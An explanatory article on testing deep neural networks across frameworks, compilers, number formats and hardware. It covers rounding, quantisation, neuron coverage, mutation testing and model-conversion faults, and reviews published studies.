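# Testing deep neural networks beyond the model: frameworks, compilers and hardware

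## From trained network to running system

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers. The rules for telling a cat from a dog are not written by hand but are contained in the weights, often millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. The architecture and weights together make up a trained model, which is usually what people mean when they call a network accurate or safe.

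A trained model needs other components to run, including a framework (software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, in which developers define, train and run networks), a compiler that turns the network into code for a particular device, libraries of numerical routines, and a chip. Any of them can change the model's answers. Research on testing has mostly examined the model, its data and inputs designed to fool it. Testing beyond the model also covers these other components, checking whether the same trained model still gives the same answers, and the right ones, after a change of framework, compiler or chip.

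### One photograph through a classifier

A phone picture of a dog is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Before the picture enters the network, ordinary code has to preprocess it, which means bringing it into the same form as the training images. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives the steps for that framework's ready-made classifiers. The code shrinks the picture until its shorter side has 256 pixels, cuts out the central square of 224 by 224, rescales every value to between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed average for each colour (0.485 for red) and divides by a fixed spread (0.229 for red). A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after rescaling and 0.074 after the last two operations. If a developer forgets those two operations, the program doesn't crash, but the network receives 0.502 and classifies a picture with the wrong colour values. The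 same page warns that no standard recipe exists, because the right steps depend on how the developers trained each model, and that the wrong steps can lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs.

Preprocessing gives the network a block of 3 × 224 × 224 numbers, 150,528 in all. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in experiments on image classifiers, most layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across their input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the products. A large sum means that the filter's pattern, such as an edge, occurs there. The sums form a new grid. A simple function then transforms them, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero, and the next layer repeats the process. A three-by-three filter over three colours adds 27 products at each position, while a single sum deeper in the network can have thousands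 of terms.

The network outputs a list of scores, one for each class. ImageNet, the photo collection researchers use to train and compare most image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. The class with the highest score is the top-1 label. If "golden retriever" scores highest at 9.1 and "Labrador" scores 8.7, the label is golden retriever, and it doesn't change if both scores move by 0.1.

### The five layers of the stack

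In the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*, Louloudakis (2025) groups the factors that go into a network's output into five layers: datasets, models, frameworks, compiler optimisations and hardware. The last three, along with numerical libraries, make up the computational environment. A configuration is one specific combination of framework, compiler settings, number format, libraries and chip. In practice, the datasets and model leave a good deal about the output undetermined, although in theory they settle it completely, since the data shaped the weights, and the weights and architecture define a function.

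Operations with the same name can work differently in different frameworks, and Louloudakis mentions padding as an example. A filter that extends past the edge of an image needs values to multiply there, usually zeros, and PyTorch and Keras (a framework closely tied to TensorFlow) place the zeros differently. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and a three-by-three filter moves two pixels at a time. PyTorch's usual setting for such a filter adds a column of zeros on each side, while the corresponding Keras setting adds one only on the right. Both produce a grid 112 wide, so the shapes match and no error message appears, but every filter position is shifted by one pixel. Developers often translate a trained model from one framework's format to another's without retraining it. This step, called conversion, has to account for every such difference.

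The compiler rewrites the network so that it runs faster. It may compute in advance whatever does not depend on the input, or merge neighbouring operations into a single kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. In exact arithmetic, these changes would not alter the result. Some settings, such as "fast-math", go further and give up some precision for speed by permitting code that departs from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), an account of a language model whose training outsiders can recheck step by step, explains that a chip can evaluate even the simple expression *a* × *b* + *c* either with one fused instruction, which rounds once, or with a multiplication and then an addition, which rounds twice. The two results can differ in the last digit, and compilers make different choices for different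 chips.

Numerical libraries supply ready-made kernels. The software that runs the network often chooses among them at start-up, based on the features it detects on the chip, and its choice may not match the developer's request. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, requested the XNNPACK kernel library on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The software accepted the setting without an error but ran everything on its default kernels. The problem showed only in the records of the individual runs, and the researchers had to exclude those runs from their evidence.

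Finally, the hardware affects the order of additions and how extreme values are handled. Arithmetic on numbers very close to zero is slow. Apple's graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once) therefore replace such numbers with zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default, as Donaghy and colleagues report.

### The theoretical model and the deployed model

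"The model" can thus mean two different mathematical objects. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives each its own symbol. The theoretical model is a function *f*(*x*; *θ*) evaluated in exact arithmetic, where *x* is the input, a list of real numbers, and *θ* stands for the weights. Its value is a list of real scores, one for each class, and the label is the position of the largest score.

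The deployed model is *r*(*x*; *θ*, *E*), where *E* is every detail of the environment, including the number format and the order of operations. The model's inputs and outputs are limited to values that the number format can represent. If the order of operations varies from run to run, a single input can have several possible outputs, and Szász and colleagues then let *r*(*x*; *θ*, *E*) stand for the set of all outputs with nonzero probability.

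In general, *r* and *f* give different values for the same input. The environment may not be able to represent the weights exactly, and even if it can, the intermediate results need rounding. Exact agreement requires the result of every step to fit the number format without rounding, which is rare.

One trained model in ten configurations therefore has one *f* and up to ten different *r*'s. In practice, nobody runs the *f* of a large network. The accuracy reported in a paper is measured on *r* in a particular environment, and anyone who relies on that figure elsewhere assumes that the change of environment does not matter. This assumption often holds, but the architecture and weights alone cannot confirm it, because it is about *r*. Nearly every deployed model has a gap between *f* and *r*, so a gap is not in itself a fault. A tester has to decide which gaps are too large, and it helps to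 know where the harmless ones come from.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. The 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, and PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) gives its precision as about seven decimal digits. Representable numbers are close together near zero and further apart as they grow, so that around 100,000,000 they are 8 apart.

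Now compute the same sum in two orders:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the format cannot represent the exact intermediate result, 100,000,001. The nearest values on either side are 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so the result rounds to 100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 is kept. Both results follow the standard, and no component has malfunctioned. In 64-bit arithmetic, which has 52 bits for the digits, both orders give 1.

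Sums in a neural network rarely go wrong so badly, but they are long, and the order of addition still affects the result. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) summed lists of random numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, then shuffled the lists and summed them again. With 100 numbers the totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and with a million by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also repeated one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different totals, which differed only in the last two of seventeen digits. When they forced a fixed order, all ten totals were identical.

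Parallel hardware routinely changes the order in which numbers are added. A single processor core may add a list from one end to the other. A GPU may split the list among thousands of lanes, each of which adds up a part, and then combine the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the hardware. If each lane adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on timing, and the total can change between two runs on the same chip.

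For this reason, Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible if it returns the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Frameworks commonly offer a deterministic mode, which ensures determinism but does not guarantee reproducibility. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations or across releases.

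These numerical differences may not change the label at all. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small classifier over 1,000 images on one Raspberry Pi and changed only the kernel library (this time with a version of the software in which XNNPACK did run). All 1,000 outputs changed, still agreeing on average in about 15 of the 23 mantissa bits, but none of the top-1 labels did. The network had only 12 layers and ten classes, so this result may not hold for larger ones. In any classifier, though, a rounding difference can change the top-1 label only if the two highest scores are close enough for it to reverse their order. Rounding differences can still affect software that uses the scores themselves, for instance to flag low-confidence answers, even when the label stays the same.

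### Quantisation

Rounding comes with the number format, whether anyone wants it or not. Quantisation is a change that engineers make on purpose: they store or compute the network's numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and time. In the common 8-bit form, each number *x* becomes a whole number *q* by the rule

*q* = round(*x* / *s*) + *z*

where *s* is a scale and *z* is the whole number that stands for zero. Take *s* = 0.02 and *z* = 0. A weight of 0.137 gives 6.85, which rounds to 7, and 7 stands for 0.14. The weight has changed by about 2 per cent, whereas 32-bit rounding would have changed it by less than one part in ten million. Engineers can apply the rule to a finished network without retraining it. They run some sample inputs through the network to see how large its intermediate values get, and set the scales accordingly.

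In the same Raspberry Pi experiments, the 8-bit quantised version of the small classifier gave byte-identical outputs on four different boards and with both kernel libraries, despite its much coarser numbers. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits into the space that the chip reserves for it. This condition can fail on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers, where Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra identify an instruction for 8-bit arithmetic that caps intermediate sums when they grow too large. Where the condition holds, a quantised model can behave more uniformly across devices than a 32-bit version, even if it is further from the original theoretical model.

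### Terms from software testing

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines machine learning testing as any activity that aims to reveal a mismatch between what a machine learning system does and what it should do. The cause may lie in the data, in the program that trains the network or in the framework. To notice a mismatch, a tester needs a test oracle, which is any means of determining the correct output. Arithmetic can serve as the oracle for a pocket calculator. For photographs, the oracle is usually a person who has labelled them, which is slow and expensive, and most inputs that a network receives in use have no label.

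When testers don't know the correct output, one option is to check a relation between several outputs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the sine function. Because sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*), a program that returns different values for the two has a fault, whatever the true value is. Similarly, an image classifier should give a photograph and a slightly darker copy the same label.

Differential testing gives the same inputs to two implementations and treats a difference in output as a possible fault. It suits the stack well, and Louloudakis uses a tool based on it, DeltaNN, to compare configurations. The usual measure for classifiers is label disagreement, the share of inputs on which two versions give different top-1 labels. Two versions can disagree often and still have the same accuracy. For example, if each classifies 80 of 100 images correctly but they fail on different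 images, they disagree on 40. Differential testing misses faults that both implementations share, because these produce no difference in output.

Mutation testing checks how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester introduces small faults into a program, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in the code that runs on the chip, and then runs the tests. If every test still passes despite a fault, there is a gap in the tests.

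Most of the errors that make this testing necessary are silent, meaning they give wrong results without a crash or a warning. They can come from forgotten preprocessing, shifted padding or miscompilation, in which a compiler produces code that behaves differently from the original program. A user who sees a golden retriever labelled "Labrador" cannot tell whether the network never learned the difference or a kernel computed a wrong sum. Comparing numerical outputs instead of labels helps, but correct configurations seldom agree to the last bit, so the tester has to set a tolerance. Some tests of CP2K, a quantum-mechanical simulation program, allow a deviation of only 10⁻¹⁴, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues point out that reordering a long sum can cause a larger one. A looser tolerance prevents these false alarms but also lets small genuine faults through.

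## What tests of neural networks have examined

Most published tests of neural networks change the input and keep everything that computes the output fixed. In the broadest count, Zhang and colleagues collected 144 papers on machine learning testing up to mid-2019. Of these, 38.7 per cent tested correctness, 26.8 per cent robustness and security, and 12 per cent fairness. Efficiency and privacy had fewer than six papers each. The survey's scope partly explains this pattern. Although they note that a machine learning system may include hardware, Zhang and colleagues collected only work on software testing, so their figures don't measure how much research on hardware existed elsewhere.

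In a smaller review, *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) selected 37 papers from 1,654 and called for more work on non-functional testing, which covers qualities such as speed, security and reliability. Later surveys have tended to specialise. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) found 89 papers on that one family of methods, all of them about the model. They list testing deep learning libraries as a separate subject with its own survey.

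The main families of tests differ in what the tester changes:

| Kind of test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | The input, by an amount a person would hardly notice | How small a change alters the label | Trained model and computational environment |
| Simulated weather and similar effects | The input, visibly, but without changing the right answer | How often the output changes when it should not | Trained model and computational environment |
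| Neuron coverage | The set of test inputs | The share of neurons that the set activates | Trained model and computational environment |
| Mutation of models | The trained model, or the data and program that produce it | How many test inputs reveal the change | Test inputs and computational environment |

### A broad definition of robustness

Nothing in the usual definition of robustness limits it to inputs. Zhang and colleagues start from an engineering standard that asks whether a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or "stressful environmental conditions". They then express robustness as a subtraction. If *E*(*S*) is the probability that a system *S* gives the right answer, and *S*′ is the same system after some disturbance, then

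*r* = *E*(*S*) − *E*(*S*′)

A classifier that labels 90 of 100 images correctly before the disturbance and 84 afterwards has an *r* of 0.06. A smaller *r* means a more robust system. The disturbance may affect any component, "such as the data, the learning program, or the framework". The learning program is the code that developers write to build and train the model.

By this definition, running a trained model in a second framework and measuring its accuracy again is a robustness test. The test is coarse because accuracy can stay the same even when many predicted labels change.

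*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 400 papers and standards. Their definitions of robustness cover disturbances from data, hardware and the operating environment, but the research dealt mainly with abnormal input data. Wang and colleagues divide robustness to such data into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately altered inputs, and corruption robustness, which concerns accidental changes such as blur, snow or a faulty transmission.

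### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a copy of an ordinary input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network give a different answer, although a person sees the same picture. Zhang and colleagues give the standard definition of robustness against such changes. A model *h* is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance *δ*, if

for every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ₚ ≤ *δ*, *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′)

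The double bars stand for the distance between two images, and *p* determines how to measure it. With *p* = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single number. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, a *δ* of 0.01 lets all 150,528 numbers change by up to about two and a half steps each on the original scale of 0 to 255. With *p* = 2, the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and changing every number by 0.01 gives a distance of about 3.9. With *p* = 0, the distance is the number of values that differ, however large the differences are.

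This definition provides a test oracle. If the change is too small for a person to notice, the correct label stays the same, so nobody has to label the new image. But the definition only requires the two labels to match, so a network that labels a picture of a dog as a cat, and does the same for every nearby picture, is locally robust at that picture. Local robustness at one picture also doesn't imply local robustness at another, so researchers usually report a figure over many inputs, such as the share of inputs with an adversarial copy nearby or the average distance to the nearest one.

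A search for adversarial inputs can only show that a network is not robust. If testers find one at a distance of 0.02, the network fails the definition for every *δ* of 0.02 or more. If they find none, a better search might still find one, and ruling that out requires a proof, known as a robustness certificate. The equation has the same *h* on both sides, so the definition does not cover a second version of the model that runs on another chip and labels the unaltered picture differently.

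Zhang and colleagues report a common criticism that adversarial inputs do not represent the data a system receives in use. For example, a camera on a car is far more likely to record rain than a pattern someone computed for one particular network.

### Simulated weather

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that makes test images for self-driving cars by applying nine transformations to existing images, including rotation, blurring, fog and rain. The tool changes brightness by adding the same number to every pixel, and contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same number. The tested networks receive a picture from the car's camera and output a steering angle.

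Tian and colleagues use a relation between two outputs as their test oracle. A car should steer about the same on a given stretch of road in good light or poor, so they count a large difference between the two steering angles as an error. They found thousands of errors in three networks that had done well in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. They allowed some difference because a small correction to the steering may be harmless, and the number of errors depends on how much they allowed.

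Developers can also add the altered images to the training data, a technique known as data augmentation. Tian and colleagues found that retraining on their synthetic images made the networks more robust, and Zhang and colleagues put the improvement in accuracy at 46 per cent. But once a developer has trained a network on simulated fog, testing it with the same simulated fog no longer shows how it copes with conditions it has not seen.

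It is also doubtful whether simulated fog resembles real fog. *DeepRoad* (2018) criticises DeepTest for simulating rain by drawing lines over the picture, because real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. DeepRoad produces snow and heavy rain with a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that learns to produce images resembling a given collection. Zhang and colleagues report that the collection included snowy and rainy scenes from YouTube videos, but they warn that people sometimes can't recognise the pictures that such tools generate. If a network fails on a picture like that, it is hard to say whether the network is at fault.

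### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during a set of tests. A line that never runs may contain a fault the tests missed. The measure is almost useless for neural networks, because a network runs the same few multiply and add instructions on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input ran all of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons.

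A neuron is a single unit of a layer, which combines its inputs into one output value. In a convolutional layer, researchers usually treat each filter as a neuron and average its results over the whole image. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. For a set of test inputs *T*, a threshold *t* and a network with the set of neurons *N*,

neuron coverage = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

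where out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. The formula as printed in the paper requires a neuron to exceed the threshold for all inputs, but the accompanying algorithm counts it as soon as one input activates it.

Suppose a network has four neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and two photographs produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
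| Photograph A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Photograph B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Each photograph alone activates two of the four neurons, for a coverage of 50 per cent. Together they activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the pair's coverage is 75 per cent, and a tester would look for a third photograph that activates neuron 4. With a threshold of 0.75, the same pair covers only neuron 1, or 25 per cent. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match. They also don't show whether the kernels computed the neurons' values correctly, since a wrong value can also exceed the threshold.

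DeepXplore combines this measure with differential testing. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. The tool started with inputs on which all three networks for a dataset agreed. It altered each input until one network disagreed with the others, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had missed. It could change images only by making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding dark specks like dirt on a lens. One driving network steered left on a picture of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

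Every experiment ran on one laptop with one version each of TensorFlow and Keras. This was good practice for testing the networks, because with the environment fixed, any disagreement had to come from the networks themselves. To examine the environment, a tester would need to run one network in several environments.

### Does coverage find faults?

Other researchers soon refined the measure. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a dozen versions. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach, and another counts outputs outside the expected range. All of them depend on the assumption that a test set with higher coverage is better at finding faults.

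Two 2019 papers questioned the value of coverage in testing neural networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* reports that raising coverage did not help to make networks more robust. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* notes that tools such as DeepXplore search for wrong answers and high coverage at the same time, so their earlier success in finding faults probably came from the search for wrong answers.

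Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest of the early experiments in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two established methods for producing adversarial inputs and added a term that rewards activity spread over many neurons. By varying the strength of this term, they generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, and checked whether the sets with higher coverage were better. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of successful adversarial inputs, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative link in 44 of 64 results.

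These results concern one kind of fault, since the experiment counted only successful adversarial inputs as "defects". Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. They note that studies of ordinary software have raised similar doubts about code coverage.

Some evidence suggests that coverage leads testers to defects they would otherwise miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier finding that coverage-driven tools uncover fewer defects than gradient-based ones, which calculate directly how each change to the input affects the output. Retraining a network with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tools had found, even when Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven tools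 to the kinds of changes that gradient-based methods can also make.

In 2026 Kim and colleagues criticised Neural Coverage (NLC), the most prominent of the newer measures. NLC measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together, without using thresholds. Kim and colleagues show with a small example that adding tests can lower the score. Two tests that give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10 have a variance, a standard measure of spread, of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the tests with the large outputs come first, and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could reduce the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no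 maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still help a tool to generate new tests.

### Tests of language models

Early tests of language software resembled those for images. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that replaces a word in a sentence with a similar one, runs both sentences through a machine translation system, and reports an error if the translations differ in more than the replaced word.

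Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, later applied several coverage measures to transformer-based language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They measured the coverage of a set of ordinary texts, then added either adversarial texts, which made the model answer wrongly, or texts with noise that did not change its answer. If coverage is a sign of faults, the adversarial texts should raise it much more than the noisy texts do.

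Adversarial texts raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than noise did. The measure that counts outputs outside the usual range rose by 0.221 with adversarial texts and by 0.216 with noise among models that generate text one piece at a time, such as Llama-2. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so they are probably real, but they are too small for a tester to use to identify which texts cause errors. Some measures could not rise. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, the ordinary texts already activated every neuron in BERT.

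Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues built less varied test sets by keeping a tenth of the texts and filling the rest of the set with slight variations on them. The coverage scores put the test sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. The experiment follows the method used to evaluate NLC, but Kim and colleagues reject that method because it assumes that a more varied set should have higher coverage. Even if that assumption holds, a tester can use coverage to learn whether a set of texts is varied, but not whether the model handles them correctly.

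### Mutated models

Zhang and colleagues describe DeepMutation, a tool that applies mutation testing to neural networks. It makes small changes to the training data, the training program or the trained model, for instance by altering some of the model's weights. The tester runs the same inputs through the original and the altered version, or mutant, and counts how many results change. If 6 of 200 test images get a different label, the mutation score is 3 per cent. A low score suggests that the test set would miss a small fault in the model.

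The inputs that reveal a mutant most easily are close to a decision boundary, where the two highest scores are nearly equal. Rounding affects the labels of these same inputs, so a test set with a high mutation score might also be good for comparing environments. Adversarial inputs are often close to a boundary too. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used sensitivity to mutation to detect adversarial images. They detected 96.4 per cent of those among handwritten digits, with 74 mutations, and 90.6 per cent among small colour photographs, with 86 mutations.

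Quantisation, like mutation, alters the weights slightly, but a quantised model replaces the original in use, while a mutant serves only to grade the test inputs. It is unclear which mutations resemble real faults. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that tried five kinds of mutation on handwritten digits and concluded that each field of application needs its own mutations.

### Tests that reached below the model

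A few of the 144 papers examined the computational environment. Some looked for faults in frameworks. A group led by Saurabh Jha deliberately introduced faults into self-driving systems. Their tool AVFI imitates hardware errors in a vehicle's sensors, processors or memory. A second tool, Kayotee, can flip individual bits inside the processors while a simulated car drives, and the simulation responds to what the car does. Researchers can follow an error from the processor to the car's steering, or see later calculations cancel it out.

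Most random faults have no serious effect, so finding the dangerous ones by trial and error takes a long time. The group's third tool, DriveFI, uses a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults, in which traffic situations, are most likely to endanger the car. In tests on two production-grade systems, from Nvidia and Baidu, it found many situations in which a fault led to a safety violation. These experiments measured whether the car stayed safe, which is a more demanding test than checking whether a classifier's output label stayed the same, but it requires a complete vehicle system and a simulator.

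TensorFuzz, another tool in the survey, is closer to an ordinary test of a network. It generates inputs and looks for, among other things, those on which a network and its quantised version disagree. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a method for generating test inputs, not as a test of deployment. They list testing models on diverse devices and testing the deployment process itself among the challenges still open in 2019.

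## Why testing centred on the model and its data

Researchers who test a network in one computational environment and rely on the results in others rarely defend that step. A reasonable defence would have four premises:

1. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, and so from its training data.
2. The stack computes the model faithfully.
3. Any remaining deviations are too small to matter.
4. The people who maintain the stack find its faults.

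If all four are true, a tester can examine a network on one laptop and expect the same answers on a phone.

### Behaviour comes from the weights and data

Changing the weights of a program that recognises dogs can make it recognise tumours instead, whereas running it on a different chip leaves it recognising dogs. This is a good reason to look at the model first. Changes to the data or weights can also greatly affect accuracy. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that wrongly labelled pictures in the training data lowered the accuracy of a network for sorting recyclable waste by 4.89 per cent. Random changes to the weights of another image classifier, which had been 77.24 per cent accurate, lowered its accuracy by 34.75 per cent.

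But training also runs on a stack. In *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2018) trained four image classifiers in each of three frameworks, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch, with the same architectures and training settings. They picked one good model per framework and attacked it with adversarial versions of 1,000 images that all the models had classified correctly. One kind of attack always succeeded. The success of the other two depended on the framework, but not consistently. For VGG-16, a large classifier of small colour photographs, the Torch model was the most vulnerable to both, but for LeNet-1, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, it was the least vulnerable.

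The group repeated the experiment with four frameworks in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019). This time the models trained in CNTK, Microsoft's framework, were the most robust for three of the four networks. This could be chance, because random rankings would put one framework first for at least three of the four networks in about one experiment in five. Chance also affects training itself. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, the researchers trained the same network 30 times to diagnose irregular heartbeats, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy could vary by more than 10 per cent on average.

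Comparing one model per framework can't separate the framework's effect from random variation between training runs. That would require training many copies in each framework and checking whether copies from different frameworks differ more than copies from the same one. Even if they clearly did, much of the premise would still hold, because after training the weights define the theoretical model, whichever framework produced them.

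### The stack computes the model faithfully

Popular frameworks have so many users that a fault in, say, PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication would spoil the work of thousands of people, and some would soon notice. Even Louloudakis, who thinks researchers have neglected the stack, calls frameworks' building blocks "mature and well-tested".

Some experiments support this confidence. In 2018 Guo and colleagues trained models in Theano, converted them for Torch and TensorFlow with a tool called MMdnn, and got the same predictions from every version on the test data. They also moved models from TensorFlow to a web browser, two Android phones and an iPhone. Without quantisation, accuracy never changed by more than 0.04 percentage points.

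A year later, Guo and colleagues found that using MMdnn to convert ResNet-20, another classifier of small photographs, from TensorFlow to CNTK reduced its accuracy from 82.66 to 74.35 per cent, although the weights were identical. They compared the two versions' outputs layer by layer on images that the versions labelled differently. In the first activation layer, one value was 2.50329142 in TensorFlow and 2.50329163 in CNTK, which is an ordinary rounding difference. In the last layer, class 0 had the highest score in TensorFlow, 5.76, but scored only 1.92 in CNTK, where class 8 was highest with 4.97.

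Guo and colleagues concluded that small computing differences had grown from layer to layer. This may be right, but a faulty conversion of a middle layer would leave the same traces. That explanation seems at least as likely, since most of the other converted models kept their accuracy.

ResNet-20 also did worse in web browsers, where its accuracy was 77.08 per cent in Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Three browsers from different makers are unlikely to share a fault, so the cause was probably the conversion or TensorFlow.js, the library that ran the network in all three. Guo and colleagues reported a bug, which the developers confirmed. In the 2018 study, a network of the same design had lost no accuracy in Chrome. A successful test of one trained copy with one set of software versions is therefore weak evidence about other copies or other versions.

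Frameworks can be mature while the tools that connect them are not. Louloudakis, too, found that many conversions changed a network's answers. Such cases show that the stack is not always faithful, but it could still be faithful nearly all the time. To measure the failure rate, researchers could take a representative sample of deployed models, convert and compile them as developers normally do, and count how many give outputs that rounding cannot explain.

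### The remaining differences are too small to matter

Rounding changes a label only when the two highest scores are almost equal, which should be rare. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* (2022) by running four image classifiers on 5,500 photographs at three levels of compiler optimisation, the highest of which included fast-math. No labels changed. The classifiers are only about 71 to 82 per cent accurate, so a tester with limited time has good reason to work on the model's own mistakes.

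Finding no changes in 5,500 photographs, however, does not show that changes never occur. If a new optimisation level altered one label in 1,800, a random sample of 5,500 would show no change about 5 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore cannot rule out rates slightly below that, which would change several hundred labels a day in a service that classifies a million pictures daily.

Standard test images can also hide a difference. In 2019 Guo and colleagues measured accuracy before and after quantisation on a Nexus 6, an Android phone, with the standard images and with a second set that they had generated themselves:

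| Network | Standard images, before and after (%) | Generated images, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.70 → 98.69 | 87.42 → 82.32 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.13 → 99.13 | 89.24 → 83.31 |
| ResNet-20 | 83.05 → 83.06 | 77.70 → 73.49 |
| VGG-16 | 84.20 → 84.19 | 79.25 → 75.28 |

Quantisation caused no apparent loss of accuracy on the standard images, but on the generated images accuracy fell by about four to six percentage points. The loss depended on the number of bits. On iPhones, VGG-16 used 16 bits per weight and lost almost no accuracy on either set. These results show that quantisation can reduce accuracy, but they do not show that users would often see the effect, because phone cameras do not take generated images.

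Training a network to cope with altered inputs may do little to help it cope with an altered stack. *SysNoise* (2023) is a benchmark of differences between the systems on which networks are trained and those on which they run. In its tests on more than 20 models for image and language tasks, neither data augmentation nor adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data, helped much with these differences.

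Speed also matters, because in a moving car a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. In the 2022 experiments, one network ran 81.8 per cent slower at the highest optimisation level than at the lowest.

How small the differences must be depends on what the network is for, since a changed label that is only a nuisance in a photo album is a hazard in a pedestrian detector. To decide whether the premise holds for a particular product, its developers would have to set an acceptable rate of label disagreement in advance, then measure the rate on enough inputs from actual use to detect rare changes.

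### Maintainers find the faults

Testers of networks can leave the stack to its makers, just as the programmer of an online shop does not check whether the processor multiplies correctly. The makers of frameworks, compilers and chips know their own products, have tests for them and can repair a fault once for everybody. A tester of networks who finds the same fault can usually only report it. If every team that deploys a network also tested the stack, thousands of teams would repeat the same work. Researchers also help the maintainers, and *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys their work on finding faults in frameworks, compilers and hardware libraries.

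But some faults get past them. The browser problem came to light only when outside researchers ran one particular network, and in 2018 they had already found a possible bug in MMdnn. That tool may no longer have a maintainer. Louloudakis reports that it was last updated in August 2020 and still relied on PyTorch 0.4.0 when the current version was 2.5.1. Research has gaps too. According to *Deep Learning Library Testing*, existing work concentrates on crashes and numerical errors and rarely looks for other faults, such as those that make a library slow.

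A division of labour works best when people can test each part separately. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this difficult because low accuracy typically results from the training data, the program and the framework together, and one component may amplify or suppress another's errors. A library's maintainers can check that an operation meets its specification, but they cannot test it in every network that will use it.

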